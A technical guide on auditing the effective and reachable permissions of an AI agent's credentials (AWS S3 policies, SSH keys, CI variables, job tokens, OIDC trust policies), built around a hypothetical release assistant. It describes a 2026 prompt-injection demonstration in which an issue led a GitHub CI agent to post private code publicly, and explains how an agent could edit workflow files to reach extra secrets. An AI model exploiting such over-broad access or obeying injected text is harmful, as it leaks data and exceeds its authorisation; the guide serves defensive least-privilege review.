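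The agent may also be able to change whether a condition holds. If the agent in this example can edit tags, it can put `env=staging` on a production server and then restart it. A tag condition therefore limits the agent only if the agent can't change the relevant tags. The agent can't change the provider's clock, but it could wait until midnight or be started then by a scheduled job. For a network condition, the reviewer has to check where the agent runs and whether it can send requests through another machine.

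Changes to access can take time to reach all of Google's systems, so an agent may be able to use a role for a while after someone removes it.

### The release assistant's AWS role

The assistant has to upload files to one bucket, `shop-staging`. Its role has a single identity policy:

```
"Effect": "Allow",
"Action": "s3:*",
"Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::shop-*"
```

A developer might have written this broader policy after a narrower one caused an error. AWS warns that teams often expand an agent's permissions after access-denied messages, without asking whether the agent should have needed the access.

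The company's account has four buckets that match:

| Bucket | Contents |
|---|---|
| `shop-staging` | Files for the next release |
| `shop-assets` | Images and scripts for the live website |
| `shop-orders` | Exports of customer orders |
| `shop-backups` | Database backups |

The organization has an SCP that denies `s3:DeleteBucket` everywhere. The role has no permissions boundary or session policy, the buckets have no policies, and there are no other denials. Everything is in one account, so the role can do everything the identity policy allows except delete buckets. The pattern `shop-*` matches files as well as buckets, because the asterisk can match slashes.

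| Operation | AWS action | Buckets where the assistant can do it | Required for its job |
|---|---|---|---|
| List files | `s3:ListBucket` | All four | No |
| Read a file | `s3:GetObject` | All four | No |
| Upload or overwrite a file | `s3:PutObject` | All four | `shop-staging` only |
| Delete a file | `s3:DeleteObject` | All four | No |
| Permanently delete a file's older versions | `s3:DeleteObjectVersion` | All four | No |
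| Change who can access a bucket | `s3:PutBucketPolicy` | All four | No |
| Set files to expire automatically | `s3:PutLifecycleConfiguration` | All four | No |
| Delete a bucket | `s3:DeleteBucket` | None | No |

Counting only listing, reading, uploading and deleting files, the assistant has 16 permissions across the four buckets and needs one of them.

The organization's denial protects very little, because the assistant can still delete every backup in `shop-backups`, though not the bucket itself. S3 can keep older versions of a file after someone deletes it, but `s3:*` also allows the assistant to delete those versions. Even if the organization denied both kinds of file deletion, the assistant could set an expiry rule that makes S3 delete the files. It could also overwrite files. On `shop-assets`, replacing one script could do more harm than deleting it, because the live website would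 serve the new version to customers.

Encryption may shorten the list. If the company encrypts `shop-orders` with its own key in AWS's Key Management Service, the assistant also needs permission to use that key to read the files. The role's policy doesn't grant that permission, so the reviewer should check whether the key's policy does. Without the permission, the assistant couldn't read the customer orders, but it could still delete them.

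Only four buckets match today, but if someone creates `shop-payroll` next month, the assistant will immediately be able to read and delete its files. The assistant can also create buckets whose names begin with `shop-`.

Bucket ARNs don't contain an account number, so the pattern also matches buckets that belong to other AWS customers. This alone doesn't give the assistant access to them, because a request between accounts needs permission from both. The company's account already grants its permission, so an outsider could create a bucket with a name such as `shop-exports-archive` and write a bucket policy that lets the assistant upload to it. If the assistant then followed a malicious instruction to copy customer orders there, AWS would allow the upload, since no SCP forbids it.

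A policy that suits the job is no longer than the current one:

```
"Effect": "Allow",
"Action": "s3:PutObject",
"Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::shop-staging/*"
```

The assistant could still overwrite files in the staging bucket, because S3 uses the same action for uploading a new file and replacing an old one. It couldn't list, read or delete anything, and it couldn't access the other buckets. Upload tools that first list the bucket's contents to see which files have changed would fail under this policy. The developer could then add `s3:ListBucket` on `shop-staging` instead of going back to `s3:*`.

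If other programs depended on the broad role, the company could give the assistant a session policy with the same narrow permission. That works only if another program requests the credentials and hands them to the assistant, because an assistant that can request them itself can leave out the session policy and get all the role's permissions.

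## SSH keys and the hosts that accept them

The release assistant uses its SSH key to restart one service on one staging host. The reviewer could look up the AWS role's policies with the provider, but nobody keeps a similar record for an SSH key. The assistant holds the private half of the key, and an administrator copies the public half to each host that should accept it. Neither half lists hosts, accounts or operations.

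Each host has a list of accepted keys for each user account. If a host lists the key for an account called `deploy`, anyone with the private key can log in there as `deploy` and do whatever that account can do. The reviewer therefore has to find every combination of host and account that accepts the key and work out what each account can do.

The assistant's machine doesn't have a list of the hosts that accept its SSH key. It probably has a file called `known_hosts`, but that only lists hosts it has connected to before. Some of those hosts may no longer accept the key, and the file may be missing others that do.

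### How a host decides

The most common SSH server is OpenSSH, whose server program is called sshd. A login with a key goes through these steps:

1. The client names an account and offers a public key.
2. sshd looks for the key among those authorized for that account. By default, it reads `.ssh/authorized_keys` and `.ssh/authorized_keys2` in the account's home directory, according to the manual page, OpenBSD's *sshd*. An administrator can choose other files, or have sshd run a program that looks up keys in a central directory.
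3. sshd applies any options on the key's line, such as a list of permitted source addresses.
4. The client proves that it has the private key by signing data that is unique to the session. The server may then ask for something else too, such as a password.
5. sshd takes on the account's privileges and starts a shell or runs a command.

A company that introduces a central directory may still have old keys in the local files. Hosts normally accept a key from either place, so the old keys keep working until an administrator removes them or configures the hosts to ignore the local files.

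### Options that narrow a key

A line in `authorized_keys` can have options in front of the key. Without them, the key gives its holder everything the account can do. The most useful options for an agent are:

| Option | What it does | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| `command="..."` | Runs this command, whatever the client asked for | Port forwarding |
| `from="..."` | Accepts the key only from certain addresses or host names | Anything running on a permitted machine |
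| `expiry-time="..."` | Refuses the key after a certain time | The same key on other hosts |
| `restrict` | Blocks forwarding, interactive terminals and the account's SSH startup script | Commands that don't need a terminal |

Port forwarding lets a client send network traffic through the host, for example to a database that only the host can reach. OpenBSD warns that a client can still request forwarding when the key has a forced command, so an administrator should normally use `restrict` and `command` together. `restrict` alone blocks forwarding and interactive terminals, but an agent can still delete files without a terminal.

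The reviewer also has to read the program that a forced command runs. sshd ignores the command the client asked for, but passes its text to the program in the variable `SSH_ORIGINAL_COMMAND`. Some programs use the text to choose between a few permitted actions. If a program executes the text, the forced command restricts nothing.

A source address restriction mainly protects against somebody stealing the key and using it elsewhere. It doesn't restrict the agent, which already runs on a permitted machine. It may also allow more machines than the administrator intended. If the agent's network uses address translation, many machines appear to the host under one address. *Security of Interactive and Automated Access Management Using Secure Shell (SSH)* (Ylonen, Turner and colleagues, 2015) says that the restriction has to list that shared address.

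Each of these options applies only to one line on one host, so the same key can have a forced command on one machine and no restrictions on another. An account can usually edit its own `authorized_keys` file, so an agent that gets a shell on the account another way could remove the options. Ylonen and colleagues recommend moving the files to a place where only administrators can change them.

### Certificates

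An SSH certificate is a public key with an attached statement signed by a certificate authority, which is a key that the organization's hosts trust. The certificate contains some limits on its use. It lists names, which OpenSSH calls principals, and can also include a validity period, permitted source addresses and a forced command. Running `ssh-keygen -L` prints all of these.

These principals are labels, and each host's configuration determines which accounts they give access to. By default, a principal must match the account's name, so a certificate for `deploy` can be used to log in to the `deploy` account on every host that trusts the authority. An administrator can narrow this by adding a line to the staging hosts' configuration that requires the name `staging-deploy`. The certificate must contain at least one of the names on that line. sshd applies any restrictions in both the certificate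 and the line.

A new host that trusts the certificate authority will accept existing certificates without anyone copying a key to it. Ylonen and colleagues object that inspecting a host therefore doesn't show who can log in, because most organizations had no record of the certificates they had issued. This is less of a problem for someone who has the certificate of the one agent they are reviewing, because they know the names listed in it and have to find the hosts that accept those names.

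### What the account allows

Let $K$ be the set of host and account pairs that accept the key. For each host $h$ and account $a$, let $P_{h,a}$ be what the account may do and $L_{h,a}$ what the key's options allow there. Then:

$$\text{effective} = \bigcup_{(h,a)\in K} \big(P_{h,a} \cap L_{h,a}\big)$$

To work out $P_{h,a}$, the reviewer should check the following:

- **Files.** The account can change or delete any file it owns. If it owns a service's program files, an agent that is only supposed to restart the service can also replace it.
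- **Groups.** The command `id` lists the account's groups. Membership may only give access to some log files, but on a typical server the `docker` group amounts to full control of the machine, because its members can start a container with access to the whole disk.
- **Sudo rules.** Sudo lets an account run commands as another user, usually root, and `sudo -l` lists the rules. An agent that has a key but not the account's password can use only the rules that don't ask for one. A rule for restarting one service is fairly narrow, whereas a rule for editing one file in an ordinary text editor may not be, because many editors can start a shell.
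- **Network position.** The host may be able to reach databases and internal websites that the agent's own machine can't. Requests sent from it also have its address, so they may satisfy a cloud policy that only allows requests from the company network.

The account may also be able to read other credentials stored on the host, which add to the agent's reachable permissions.

### How unintended hosts come to accept a key

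An administrator may copy a machine's disk to create new hosts. If `authorized_keys` is on the disk, every copy accepts the same keys. A restriction that the administrator later adds to the original file doesn't apply to the copies.

Shared home directories have a similar effect. Many organizations keep home directories on a network drive so people find the same files on every machine. A key that someone adds for one host then works for that account on all of them.

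Configuration tools, which set up many machines from one description, can install a key on every host in a group, including hosts that join later. Some of these tools only add keys, so deleting a key from the description leaves it on the hosts.

People also reuse accounts. Adding the agent's key to an existing account, such as an `ops` account that administrators use for repairs, is quicker than creating a new one, but it gives the agent every permission the administrators needed. Ylonen and colleagues also describe mistakes, such as putting a key on the root account instead of an ordinary one, and say these can go unnoticed for years.

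The US National Institute of Standards and Technology published this guidance, which SSH's inventor, Ylonen, co-wrote, in October 2015. It says that some large companies had hundreds of thousands or even millions of keys for automated access, and that some keys gave test systems access to production systems. It gives no survey data for this, and its first two authors worked for companies that sold key-management products. Its account of how keys spread is still plausible, but the numbers are old and hard to check.

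### Keys for Git hosting

GitHub and similar services accept SSH keys without giving the holder a shell, so the key works only for reading and writing repositories. Everyone connects under the account name `git`, and the service uses the key to identify the caller.

On GitHub, a deploy key belongs to a single repository and is read-only unless the person adding it allows writing. A key on a user's account works in every repository the user can access, except those in organizations that require separate authorization for the key. If the lead engineer had added the assistant's key to their own account, the assistant could use it to read 40 repositories and push to 25. Because SSH keys don't have scopes, it could also push new workflow files, which its classic token can't do. But the key wouldn't work with GitHub's API, so the assistant couldn't use it to manage collaborators or delete a repository.

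On the agent's machine, an SSH key for a GitHub user account looks the same as a deploy key for a single repository. To tell them apart, the reviewer can run `ssh -T git@github.com` with the key. GitHub replies with the user's name for an account key and the repository's name for a deploy key.

### Collecting the authorized-key files

If the company runs the hosts, an administrator can collect every account's authorized keys and search them for the agent's key. The search should use the key's fingerprint, a short hash that `ssh-keygen -l` prints, rather than the comment that may follow the key, such as `release-assistant`. The comment is ignored by sshd, and anyone who can edit the authorized keys file can write anything there.

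The administrator should first run `sshd -T` on each host to print the settings in force, including where sshd looks for keys, whether it uses a central lookup and which certificate authorities it trusts. Settings can vary by account or source address, and the `-C` option shows which ones would apply to a particular connection.

This check finds the accounts that accept the key and the options on each authorized_keys line. It misses hosts that aren't in the company's inventory, keys stored in a central directory, and access through certificates. It can also overstate the agent's access, because sshd may reject logins to a listed account, or a firewall may block the agent from reaching the host.

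Login records don't replace the files because they show only which keys somebody has used, and a key that nobody has used for years may still work.

### Asking the host

The SSH protocol also lets a client ask whether a host would accept a public key. *The Secure Shell (SSH) Authentication Protocol* (Ylonen and Lonvick, 2006) includes this query so that a client doesn't have to unlock a private key and compute a signature for a host that will refuse it. The client sends an account name and the public key without a signature. The server replies with a refusal or, if it would accept the key, a message that repeats it. The client can stop there without logging in.

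The query needs only the public key, so a reviewer can run it without handling the private key. On hosts the company owns, the reviewer can use it to check whether a key is accepted, and it covers both keys listed in local files and keys found through a central lookup. It can also test a certificate, since the client can offer one in place of a plain key.

A yes doesn't prove that a login would succeed, because the server may require a further step. It also doesn't show whether the holder would get a shell or a forced command, or whether the account can use sudo. A no applies only to the account name and source address used in the query. OpenSSH checks the source address before answering, so it may reject a key when the query comes from the reviewer's laptop but accept the same key from the agent's machine.

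Anyone else who can reach the host can use the query. GitHub publishes its users' public keys, so an outsider can test which servers accept them. In 2021, a developer proposed changing OpenSSH to prevent this, but its maintainers replied that the behaviour was intended.

### The query at internet scale

In *Catch-22*, Munteanu, Smaragdakis and colleagues (2025) used the query to look for servers that intruders had broken into. Intruders often add their own public key to a server so they can return later. Bitdefender, a security company, gave the researchers 52 such keys. The researchers tested each key with the account names `root`, `admin` and `udatabase`, which were used in 83% of the compromises in Bitdefender's data.

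Before testing the real keys on a host, the researchers sent a newly generated control key. No server could have had this key on its list, so if a server accepted it, that server's responses were useless. The control key had to be the same type as the keys under test, because some servers accepted every key of one type. The researchers sent each address at most one request an hour, and a full scan of one port took 37 days.

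| Result on SSH's standard port, April to June 2024 | Number |
|---|---|
| Hosts that completed the test | About 16.9 million |
| Hosts that returned an error or timed out | About 8.3 million |
| Hosts that said yes to the control key | About 44,000 |
| Times a host accepted one of the 52 keys | 22,938 |
| Distinct servers that accepted at least one | 16,753 |

The paper's abstract gives a higher figure of more than 21,700 systems, which seems to be a count of network addresses on the two ports the researchers scanned. One server can have several addresses. The lower figure is a count of unique host keys, which servers use to identify themselves. It could be too low because some cheap devices share a host key.

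A single key accounted for 16,535 of the 22,938 acceptances, or 72%. This shows how many machines one key can open, but not how far a company's own keys tend to spread, because intruders planted this one.

The study also shows how a reviewer could misread the servers' replies. About a third of the hosts gave no usable result, and the reviewer should mark these "unknown" instead of "no". Some newer OpenSSH servers refused a working key because the query specified an outdated signature algorithm, so the researchers' tool had to repeat the query with a newer one. Gitee, a Chinese Git hosting service, accepted some of the keys under all three account names. Munteanu and colleagues concluded that the intruders had probably registered their keys there as customers, and that nobody had broken into Gitee.

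Each query looks like a failed login in the host's logs. Germany's national incident-response team contacted the researchers because it mistook their scan for an attack. A reviewer should therefore warn whoever monitors the hosts, even before a small test.

### The release assistant's key

Suppose the company has 30 hosts, and the assistant's key is meant for one of them, `staging-1`. The line there is:

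```
restrict,from="10.0.4.7",command="/usr/local/bin/restart-shop" ssh-ed25519 AAAA... release-assistant
```

The program `restart-shop` restarts the service and ignores anything the client sends. This is about as narrow as an SSH login can be. But five other hosts also accept the key:

| Host | Account | Why it accepts the key | What the assistant can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| `staging-1` | `deploy` | It is the intended host | Restart the service |
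| `staging-2` | `deploy` | Someone copied `staging-1` before its line had any options | Run any command as `deploy` |
| `test-1` | `deploy` | An engineer tried out the key there | Run any command as `deploy` |
| `test-2` | `deploy` | It shares home directories with `test-1` | Run any command as `deploy` |
| `prod-1` | `deploy` | Its central lookup includes the key | Run any command as `deploy` |
| `prod-2` | `ops` | An engineer added the key during an outage and forgot it | Run any command as `ops`, or as root through sudo |

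All six hosts run a copy of the service. `deploy` owns the service's files, and `ops` can use sudo without a password. Counting by operation gives:

| Operation | Staging and test hosts | Production hosts | Required for its job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart the service | 4 | 2 | `staging-1` only |
| Stop the service or replace its program | 3 | 2 | No |
| Delete the service's files | 3 | 2 | No |
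| Control the whole machine as root | 0 | 1 | No |

The assistant can shut down or replace the service on two production hosts, and on one of them it can do anything. A reviewer who read only the line on `staging-1` would conclude that it can only restart one service.

Either check alone would miss a production host. Collecting the files finds five of the six hosts, but not `prod-1`, where the key is in the central directory. Querying all 30 hosts about `deploy` also finds five, but not `prod-2`, which accepts the key only for `ops`. If the reviewer sent those queries from a laptop, `staging-1` would also refuse the key, because it accepts it only from the assistant's address. It is best to collect the files first and then, from the assistant's machine, query every host with each account name they contain.

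The administrator could now remove the key from the five unintended hosts with four changes, because the two test hosts read the same file. But a disk image may still contain the key, and a host missing from the inventory may accept it. A safer fix is to create a new key for the assistant, install it only on `staging-1` with the same options, and destroy every copy of the old private key. The old entries still need removing, but the assistant can no longer use them, even on hosts that nobody has found.

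## CI variables and job tokens

The last credentials on the release assistant's list are the variables of a CI job. A CI platform such as GitHub Actions or GitLab (another code host) runs a series of commands, called a job, when something happens in a repository, such as a developer pushing a change. Many jobs have to log in to other systems to upload a build or restart a server, so the platform supplies them with secrets stored in its settings.

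A CI variable named `DEPLOY_KEY` could hold an SSH key, a cloud access key or the name of a file. Some credentials take up two variables, one for the user name and one for the password. The reviewer has to find out which variables reach the agent's job and what each one contains, then analyze each credential according to its type. For an SSH key, that means looking for the hosts that accept it.

### Which variables reach a job

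| | GitHub | GitLab |
|---|---|---|
| Where people store them | Organization, repository, environment | Instance (a whole GitLab installation), group, subgroup, project |
| What a job gets | Only the secrets that its workflow file names | Every variable from every level above it, unless a setting holds one back |
| Which value wins if two share a name | Environment, then repository, then organization | Project, then the closest subgroup, then groups further up, then instance |

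An environment is a named target for deployments, such as staging or production. GitHub's *Secrets* explains that if an environment has required reviewers, a job doesn't get the environment's secrets until one of them approves the job. An organization can also share a secret with all of its repositories, only the private ones, or a chosen list.

On GitLab, every project in a group inherits the group's variables, whether or not it uses them. According to GitLab's *CI/CD variables*, administrators can restrict a variable to certain environments, or mark it as protected so that only jobs on protected branches and tags get it. A project's settings page lists the group variables the project inherits.

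GitLab also lets people define variables in `.gitlab-ci.yml`, the file in the repository that describes the jobs, but stored variables take precedence over these. In one of GitLab's examples, the file sets `DEPLOY_TARGET` to `staging` for all jobs and to `review` for one job, but the project's settings set it to `production`, so that job deploys to production. A reviewer who read only the file would get the deployment target wrong. Someone who starts the job by hand may be able to override all three values, depending on their role and the project's settings.

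If a variable exists at two levels, the job gets only the value that takes precedence, so the reviewer can leave out the other one. GitHub's *Secrets reference* says that the platform reads organization and repository secrets when a run is queued, and environment secrets when the job starts. A queued run may therefore use the old value of an organization secret that an administrator has since replaced.

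The most direct check is to list the variables from inside the job. In bash, `compgen -e` prints their names without their values. The list will include dozens that the platform sets, most of them harmless.

### Masking

Both platforms hide secrets in job logs. When a job prints a masked variable, GitLab writes `[MASKED]` in the log instead. Commands in the job, and any agent running there, still get the real value. The agent reads a command's output directly rather than from the log, so masking doesn't keep secrets out of the model's context.

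Masking can also fail in the log itself. If the shell adds backslashes to a value such as `My[value]`, GitLab doesn't mask it. GitHub doesn't guarantee masking either, because a program can transform a secret in many ways.

GitLab's stricter "masked and hidden" setting prevents anyone from viewing a variable's value on the settings page after saving it. Jobs can still use the variable, so the setting mainly makes the review harder. The reviewer has to work out what the credential is from the job that uses it or the service that issued it. GitLab can also save a value in a temporary file and put only the file's path in the variable, so a variable that seems to contain a harmless path may lead to a private key.

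### The automatic job token

GitHub also creates a token called `GITHUB_TOKEN` for each job, so nobody has to store it. The token expires when the job ends, which limits what a thief can do with it. This doesn't limit what the agent can do, because the agent gets a new token every time it runs.

GitHub works out the token's permissions in three steps:

1. It starts with the default for the enterprise, organization or repository. A restricted default at a higher level also applies below it.
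2. If the workflow file has a `permissions` setting, GitHub uses that instead. A job can have its own setting, which replaces the one for the whole workflow.
3. If a pull request from a fork started the run, GitHub normally reduces write access to read access.

GitHub (2021) introduced the `permissions` setting in April 2021. It looks like this:

```
permissions:
  contents: read
  issues: write
```

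This token can read the repository's code and edit its issues. Every permission the list leaves out becomes "none", so the token can't publish packages or approve pull requests, even if the repository's default allows it.

A read-only default applies only when the workflow file doesn't set permissions, and the file can grant the token more access than the default, according to GitHub's documentation. The reviewer should read the file or open the log of a recent run, where the "Set up job" section lists the permissions the token had.

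`GITHUB_TOKEN` doesn't give access to other private repositories. GitLab's equivalent, `CI_JOB_TOKEN`, can work in other projects, and its permissions depend on the person who started the job. GitLab's *CI/CD job token* sets out three conditions for using it in another project:

- that project has put the job's project or group on its allowlist;
- the person who started the job is a member of that project;
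- that person may perform the operation there.

A job token's access to another project depends on that project's allowlist, so the settings of the agent's own project don't show where else its token works. The reviewer has to check the other projects' allowlists. The same job may also be able to do more when a senior engineer starts it than when a new employee does.

GitLab warns that a badly configured runner may also let someone steal tokens from other jobs. It advises against running jobs directly in the shell of a shared machine.

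### The study of 447,000 workflows

Koishybayev, Nahapetyan and colleagues (2022) published the best-known measurement of job tokens in *Characterizing the Security of Github CI Workflows*. They collected 447,238 workflow files from 213,854 public repositories and reported that 99.8% were over-privileged, which they defined as having read and write access to the repository instead of read access only.

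The study checked workflow files for the `permissions` setting but didn't test whether each workflow needed write access. About 900 files, or 0.2%, had the setting. The other 99.8% used the default, which at the time was read and write. Of the 900, only 62% limited the token to reading.

The figure therefore reflects GitHub's default much more than developers' decisions. GitHub had introduced the setting only in April 2021, and the researchers found their repositories through activity between 2019 and July 2021. An administrator could already have chosen a read-only default, which wouldn't appear in a workflow file. GitHub has no complete list of repositories with workflows, so the researchers selected repositories where GitHub's automation account had left a trace, such as a comment or a commit. This skewed the sample towards workflows that need write access.

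In February 2023, GitHub changed the default token permission to read-only for new enterprises, new organizations outside an enterprise, and new repositories in personal accounts (GitHub, 2023). Other new organizations and repositories inherit the setting of the enterprise or organization they belong to, and existing ones kept their settings, so a repository created today in an old organization can still start with a read-and-write token.

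That June, GitHub (2023) wrote that a "significant number" of workflows still had write access they didn't need, but gave no figure. It also released a tool that monitors a workflow and recommends the minimum permissions it needs. The tool is useful to reviewers, though it can't observe a step that runs only once a year.

Parkinson and colleagues still quote the 99.8% figure in 2026 as evidence that least privilege is rare in practice. It was good evidence of that in 2021, but the log of a particular agent's last run is much better evidence about that agent today.

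### Short-lived cloud identity

A job that uploads files to a cloud needs a cloud credential. The older method is to store a long-lived access key in a variable. Many companies now let the job prove its identity instead:

1. The job asks the CI platform for an identity token, a signed statement that includes the job's repository and branch.
2. The job sends this token to the cloud provider and asks for a particular role.
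3. The provider checks the signature and compares the token with the role's trust policy, which determines who may use the role.
4. If they match, the provider returns temporary credentials for the role.

This leaves no long-lived key to steal, which is a big improvement. But everything now depends on how precisely the trust policy describes the job. In GitHub's traditional format, the token has a subject such as `repo:shop-co/storefront:ref:refs/heads/main`, for a job on the main branch of the repository `storefront`. An AWS trust policy can match the subject exactly or with wildcards:

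| Pattern in the trust policy | Jobs that can use the role |
|---|---|
| `repo:shop-co/storefront:ref:refs/heads/main` | Jobs on the main branch of one repository |
| `repo:shop-co/storefront:*` | Jobs on any branch or tag of that repository, including ones for pull requests from its own branches |
| `repo:shop-co/*` | Jobs in any of the organization's repositories, including later ones |
| `repo:shop-co*` | All of the above, plus jobs in any organization whose name starts with `shop-co` |

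With the second pattern, anyone who can push a new branch can add a workflow to that branch and use the role. The last pattern is missing a slash, which lets outsiders use the role too, because anyone can register an organization called `shop-company`.

A pattern that matches several branches can also be loose. If a role trusts every branch whose name starts with `release-`, a developer can create `release-test` and use the role, unless the repository restricts who may create such branches. When a job uses an environment, the subject normally contains the environment's name instead of the branch. A policy that trusts the `production` environment therefore does not specify a branch, and the reviewer has to look up on GitHub which branches may use that environment.

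The agent's workflow file usually names one role, but the agent can ask for others. Suppose an agent sorts issues in the company's documentation repository, and its workflow has the `id-token: write` permission, which lets a job request identity tokens. If the role that deploys the website trusts `repo:shop-co/*`, the agent can use that role too. The reviewer should therefore search the trust policies in all the company's cloud accounts for patterns that match the agent's job.

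### Changing the workflow file

*Encrypted secrets*, a page from an older edition of GitHub's documentation, says that people who can edit a workflow file can use and read secrets in it. Suppose a developer can push to a repository's unprotected branches but can't open its settings. The developer can create a branch, add a workflow that names one of the repository's secrets, and have the job do anything the secret permits. Protecting the main branch doesn't prevent this, because the workflow runs from the new branch.

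An agent with write access can do the same, and it may not need to edit the workflow file. Many jobs run a build or test script from the repository, and anyone who can change that script controls what the job does with its secrets. In Koishybayev and colleagues' sample, 30.9% of repositories had at least one workflow that ran such a script.

The same study found that GitHub's runner wrote a job's secrets to a folder that every step in the job could read, including steps written by third parties. GitHub told the researchers that this was intentional but that it planned to restrict access. Unless the reviewer has checked that GitHub has since done so, it is safer to assume that an agent in one step can use every secret in the job.

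Several protections limit what somebody can gain by editing these files:

| Protection | What it prevents | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Protected variable (GitLab) | Jobs on unprotected branches getting the variable | Changes by anyone who can push or merge to a protected branch |
| Environment with required reviewers (GitHub) | A job getting the environment's secrets before approval | Whatever the job does after approval, and all secrets stored outside the environment |
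| Environment limited to certain branches (GitHub) | Jobs on other branches using the environment | Changes that reach a permitted branch |
| Mandatory review of the workflow file | Unreviewed edits on protected branches | Edits to scripts that the workflow runs |

Outsiders can propose changes to a public repository from a fork. By default, neither GitHub nor GitLab gives stored secrets to jobs from forks. On GitHub, however, the `pull_request_target` trigger makes secrets available to a workflow even for an outsider's pull request. Koishybayev and colleagues found this trigger in 3.5% of repositories. On GitLab, if a member of the original project starts a pipeline in that project for a fork's proposed change, the pipeline gets all the project's variables. GitLab tells reviewers never to do this when they have found malicious code, because the code can take even masked and protected variables.

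If an agent can write to its own repository, the reviewer should list both the secrets its job gets now and those it would get if the agent changed the workflow. On GitHub, the second list can be much longer, because the agent could edit a job that references one secret so that it references every secret available to the repository.

### An agent that reached private repositories

In 2026, the security company Noma showed how an agent in a CI job could leak private code. The agent used GitHub Agentic Workflows, which runs a language model inside GitHub Actions. According to InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026), the workflow started when someone assigned an issue in a public repository. The agent read the issue and replied in a public comment. It could also read the organization's other repositories, including private ones.

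Noma's researchers opened an issue that looked like an ordinary request from a sales executive but asked about a file in a private repository. The agent fetched the file and posted its contents publicly, as The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* describes. The researchers had no credentials for the private repository. This was a demonstration, and neither outlet reports that anyone had used the method in a real attack.

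GitHub's defaults alone would not have allowed the leak. Agentic workflows start with read-only permissions, and an agent needs additional authentication to read other private repositories, so somebody had given this agent another credential. The read-only limit didn't prevent the leak because the agent only needed to read the private code and comment publicly, and the workflow was supposed to post comments.

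The Next Web stresses that the flaw has no code fix. That is true of the model's tendency to follow instructions in the text it reads, but an organization can still remove the extra credential. GitHub would have refused the researchers if they had asked for the file themselves. They got it because the agent's credential worked both inside and outside the private repository. A technology executive quoted in InfoQ therefore goes too far in concluding that a private repository "was never a security boundary".

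A month before InfoQ's report, GitHub's *Agentic workflows no longer need a personal access token* (2026) announced that these workflows can run on the built-in job token. This removes one reason to store a broad personal token. Teams whose agents need to read several private repositories must still provide another credential, and Noma recommends limiting it to what the agent strictly needs.

### The release assistant's job

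The company keeps its code on GitHub but runs the release assistant in a GitLab job, which works on a copy of the repository. The project has two variables of its own. Listing the names from inside the job shows seven more, which it inherits:

| Variable | Set on | What it contains | What the assistant can do with it | Required for its job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `STAGING_BUCKET` | Project | The name of a bucket | Nothing by itself | Yes |
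| `STAGING_SSH_KEY` | Project | The assistant's SSH key | Log in to six hosts | `staging-1` only |
| `TEST_DB_URL` | Subgroup | A login that owns the test database's tables | Read, change or delete all of them | No |
| `SCAN_TOKEN` | Subgroup | A key for a code-scanning service | Read security reports on every project | No |
| `PACKAGE_TOKEN` | Group | A token for the company's package registry | Publish a new version of any of 12 packages | No |
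| `CHAT_WEBHOOK` | Group | A web address that contains a secret | Post messages in one chat channel | No |
| `NODE_VERSION` | Group | A version number | Nothing by itself | No |
| `LOG_LEVEL` | Instance | A setting | Nothing by itself | No |
| `PROXY_ADDRESS` | Instance | A network address without a password | Nothing by itself | No |

Five of the nine variables contain credentials. One is the SSH key, which is already in the inventory, so the reviewer only adds another location to its row. The other four are new, and the assistant needs none of them for its work. GitLab's job token also needs a row, although it isn't one of the nine variables.

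`PACKAGE_TOKEN` is the most dangerous of the new credentials. Other programs, some of them on customers' machines, install the company's 12 packages, so a bad version could run on machines the assistant can't access. The workflow description doesn't mention packages. Somebody put the token on the group because one project publishes packages, and every other project in the group got it too.

The token is masked and protected. Masking does not change what the assistant can do. Protection withholds the token from jobs on ordinary development branches, which get only the other eight variables, but the assistant prepares releases from the protected main branch, so it gets all nine.

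The best fix is to move `PACKAGE_TOKEN` from the group to the project that publishes packages. If that takes time, an administrator can add a variable with the same name and a meaningless value to the assistant's project. The project's value overrides the group's, so the job no longer gets the token. This stops working if somebody renames the group's variable.

Restricting the token to a `publish` environment would be weaker, because a job's environment is set in `.gitlab-ci.yml`, which the assistant could edit. Its GitHub token can't write new GitHub workflow files, but GitHub treats `.gitlab-ci.yml` as an ordinary file, and the lead engineer's access lets the token push to the protected main branch. GitLab would run the edited job the next time it copied the repository.

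## Permissions gained through further credentials

The release assistant can use its GitHub token to change a job that GitLab runs with GitLab's secrets. Neither a list of the token's GitHub permissions nor a list of the job's variables shows this. To find the assistant's reachable permissions, the reviewer has to start from the nine credentials found so far and follow every link to a further credential or principal until there are no more links to follow.

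### How one principal can lead to another

The main kinds of link are:

| Link | What the holder can do | What else has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Assuming a role | Get temporary credentials for an AWS role | The role's trust policy allows it |
| Impersonating a service account | Get a short-lived token for a Google service account | A grant on that account, or at a higher level, allows it |
| Creating a key | Make a new key or reset the password for another user | The other user has permissions the holder lacks |
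| Reading a secret store | Retrieve stored passwords and keys | The holder can decrypt them, and they still work |
| Changing a policy | Add a permission, remove a denial or change who may assume a role | The policy affects a principal the holder can use |
| Running code under another identity | Change or start a program that runs as another principal | That principal has permissions the holder lacks, and the code actually runs |

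Some of these permissions look harmless. Datadog Security Labs' *Introducing Pathfinding.cloud* (2025) gives the example of listing the functions in Lambda, an AWS service that runs small programs on request. The list includes each function's environment variables, where developers often put credentials. Permission to edit a function's code doesn't refer to roles, but it can let an agent do whatever the function's role allows, even if the agent isn't allowed to assume that role itself.

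An agent can also ask a more powerful service to make a change for it. For example, CloudFormation, which sets up AWS resources from a written description, can give a function a different role. Hu and Khurshid (2023), in *TAC*, reviewed more than 14,000 AWS operations and sorted the ways permissions can spread between identities into 219 templates. Of these, 149 involve using one service or identity to change another's permissions, while only 7 involve creating or resetting credentials. The numbers don't show how often each template occurs in real companies, but a reviewer who searches only for permissions to create keys or assume roles will miss most of the possibilities.

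### Repeating until nothing new appears

The reviewer can find the reachable permissions as follows:

1. Start with every credential in the inventory.
2. Work out the effective permissions of each one.
3. Find every further credential or principal that those permissions open, and check that the link's other requirements hold.
4. Add what this turns up to the inventory and go back to step 2.
5. Stop when a whole round adds nothing.

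Let $C_0$ be the set of credentials at the start. For any set of credentials $C$, let $E(C)$ be its effective permissions and $N(C)$ the further credentials that those permissions open. Each round then gives:

$$C_{n+1} = C_n \cup N(C_n)$$

When $C_{n+1} = C_n$, the reachable permissions are $E(C_n)$. If the agent can act through a principal without seeing that principal's credential, the reviewer adds the principal in the same way. If the agent can change a policy, the reviewer adds whatever the changed policy could allow.

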